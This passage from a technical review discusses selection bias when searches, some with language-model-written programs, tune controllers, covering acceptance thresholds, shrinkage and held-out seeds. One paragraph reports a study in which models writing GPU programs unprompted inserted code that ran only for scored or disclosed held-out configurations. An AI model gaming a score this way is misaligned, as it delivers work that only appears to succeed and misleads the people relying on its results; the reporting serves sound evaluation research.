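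This requires very strong evidence late in a search. With an overall risk of 5% and eight candidates per round, each comparison in the first round is allowed a risk of 0.16%. By round 50, after three acceptances, each is allowed about one in 77 trillion. A candidate would then need nearly 50 wins without a loss on the pass-or-fail tests where it and the current version differ. In experiments where a language model improved a classification program over 200 rounds, none of the changes REUSE accepted were harmful or useless, compared with up to 20.7% of those accepted by other methods. Its final programs were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. But each test set contained 2,000 or 10,000 stored examples, far more than most robot experiments could provide.

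Held-out conditions also have to stay hidden from a language model that writes the candidates. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), three models wrote programs for graphics processors, and the search scored them on a fixed set of configurations. The winners repeatedly contained code that ran only for particular configurations, although nobody had asked the models to game the score. Some of this code listed a held-out configuration that the experimenters had disclosed.

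### Shrinking the score when trials run out

If no further trials are possible, the experimenter can correct the selection score for luck by shrinking it towards the population mean. Suppose the controllers in the corridor example average 11.0 metres and their scores have a variance of 2. Four trials with e = 2 contribute an error variance of 2²/4 = 1, which leaves 1 for real differences and gives a reliability of 0.5. The corrected score is

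11.0 + 0.5 × (14.6 − 11.0) = 12.8

This estimate equals the average of the 126 fresh trials because the example assumes average luck. For a real winner, it would typically be wrong by about 0.7 metres. The error would typically be larger if the reliability came from a single search, because Hu and Tang found single-search estimates of reliability imprecise.

A few fresh trials can still improve the estimate. The average of four new trials has an error variance of 1, while the corrected score of 12.8 has an error variance of 0.5, so the corrected score gets twice the weight. If the new trials average 12.0, the combined estimate is (2 × 12.8 + 12.0)/3, or about 12.5, with a typical error of 0.6.

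Shrinkage can also correct a finalist's held-out average when the experimenter used those same trials to choose the winner. But it corrects only for luck, so an experimenter who relied on the 12.8-metre figure would still expect 3.6 metres more than the real robot achieved.

### EliteTable: ten seeds for selection and a hundred for testing

Farmer (2026), in *EliteTable*, used a language model to write Python programs for six simulated control tasks. The search kept a table of the ten best programs. In each of ten generations, the model wrote 50 candidates, each of which was a new program, an edit of an old one or a combination of old ones. Each program's search score was its average over the same ten seeds. After the search, Farmer tested the winner of every generation on 100 other seeds, which had no influence on the choice of winner.

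He ran ten searches per task. Subtracting the median held-out score from the median search score gives the following gaps:

| Task | Final search score | Final held-out score | Gap, generation 1 | Gap, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Driving a weak car uphill | −114.9 | −107.1 | −1.1 | −7.8 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −74.6 | −101.5 | 12.8 | 27.0 |
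| Landing a spacecraft | 258.0 | 214.0 | 6.3 | 44.0 |
| Walking on two legs | −7.6 | −7.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Racing a car by camera | 775.3 | 691.8 | 19.4 | 83.5 |

In three tasks, the gap between search and held-out scores at least doubled during the search, as expected when programs adapt to ten fixed seeds. Most of the improvement still carried over to the held-out seeds in two of them. The median held-out score rose 87% as much as the search score in the landing task and 88% as much in the racing task. In the jointed-arm task, the search score improved by 7.5 points, but six of the ten searches got worse on the held-out seeds. This is weak evidence of a real decline, and Farmer does not claim one.

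The weak car probably did better on the held-out seeds because the ten selection seeds gave it harder starting positions. Luck in selection cannot explain the result. Repeating the search does not average out a difference between the two sets of seeds, since all ten searches used the same two sets. Testing both sets with a program that no search had selected would measure the difference.

### A quick screen and a larger confirmation

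In *Evolving Cache Schedules for Fast Diffusion Policy Inference*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) searched for a faster way to run controllers that already worked. The controllers were diffusion policies, which start with random numbers and refine them into movements, here over 100 steps. Reusing intermediate results from earlier steps saves computation but can spoil the movements. Each candidate was a schedule that recomputed only 192 or 240 of 2,400 intermediate results.

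The search first tested each schedule in 20 simulated trials. If the schedule succeeded at least as often as the original controller, the search ran 50 more trials with independent seeds. It accepted the schedule and stopped if the new success rate was no more than a set amount below the original's. Wang and colleagues then tested the accepted schedule in another 150 trials.

The final 150 trials are necessary because the search also uses the confirmation results to select schedules. Suppose the original controller succeeds 80% of the time, the search permits no drop in success rate, and a candidate schedule has a true success rate of 70%. That schedule has a 24% chance of passing the first screen and a 1.9% chance of passing both the screen and the confirmation. If every candidate were this poor and every test used fresh seeds, the search would accept one after about 53 candidates on average.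 The accepted schedule's confirmed success rate would average 82%, 12 points above its true rate. In one set of experiments, the search tested an average of 222 schedules before it reached its target.

With 192 recomputed results, the final scores averaged 0.78 on six tasks learned from skilled demonstrators, compared with 0.80 for the original controllers. On four tasks learned from demonstrators of mixed skill, both averaged 0.79. Wang and colleagues plot search scores for two tasks but do not quantify the gap between search and final scores. Among the six tasks, Transport had the largest loss, with its success rate falling from 82% to 74%. A lucky confirmation or the permitted drop could have caused this loss. Chance in the final trials could also explain it, since the difference has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

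The reported speedup shows why a second measurement is useful. The main figure, 8.05 times faster, equals the ratio of arithmetic operation counts. But when Wang and colleagues timed the controllers on five tasks, the average time per decision fell from 449 to 132 milliseconds, which is 3.4 times faster.
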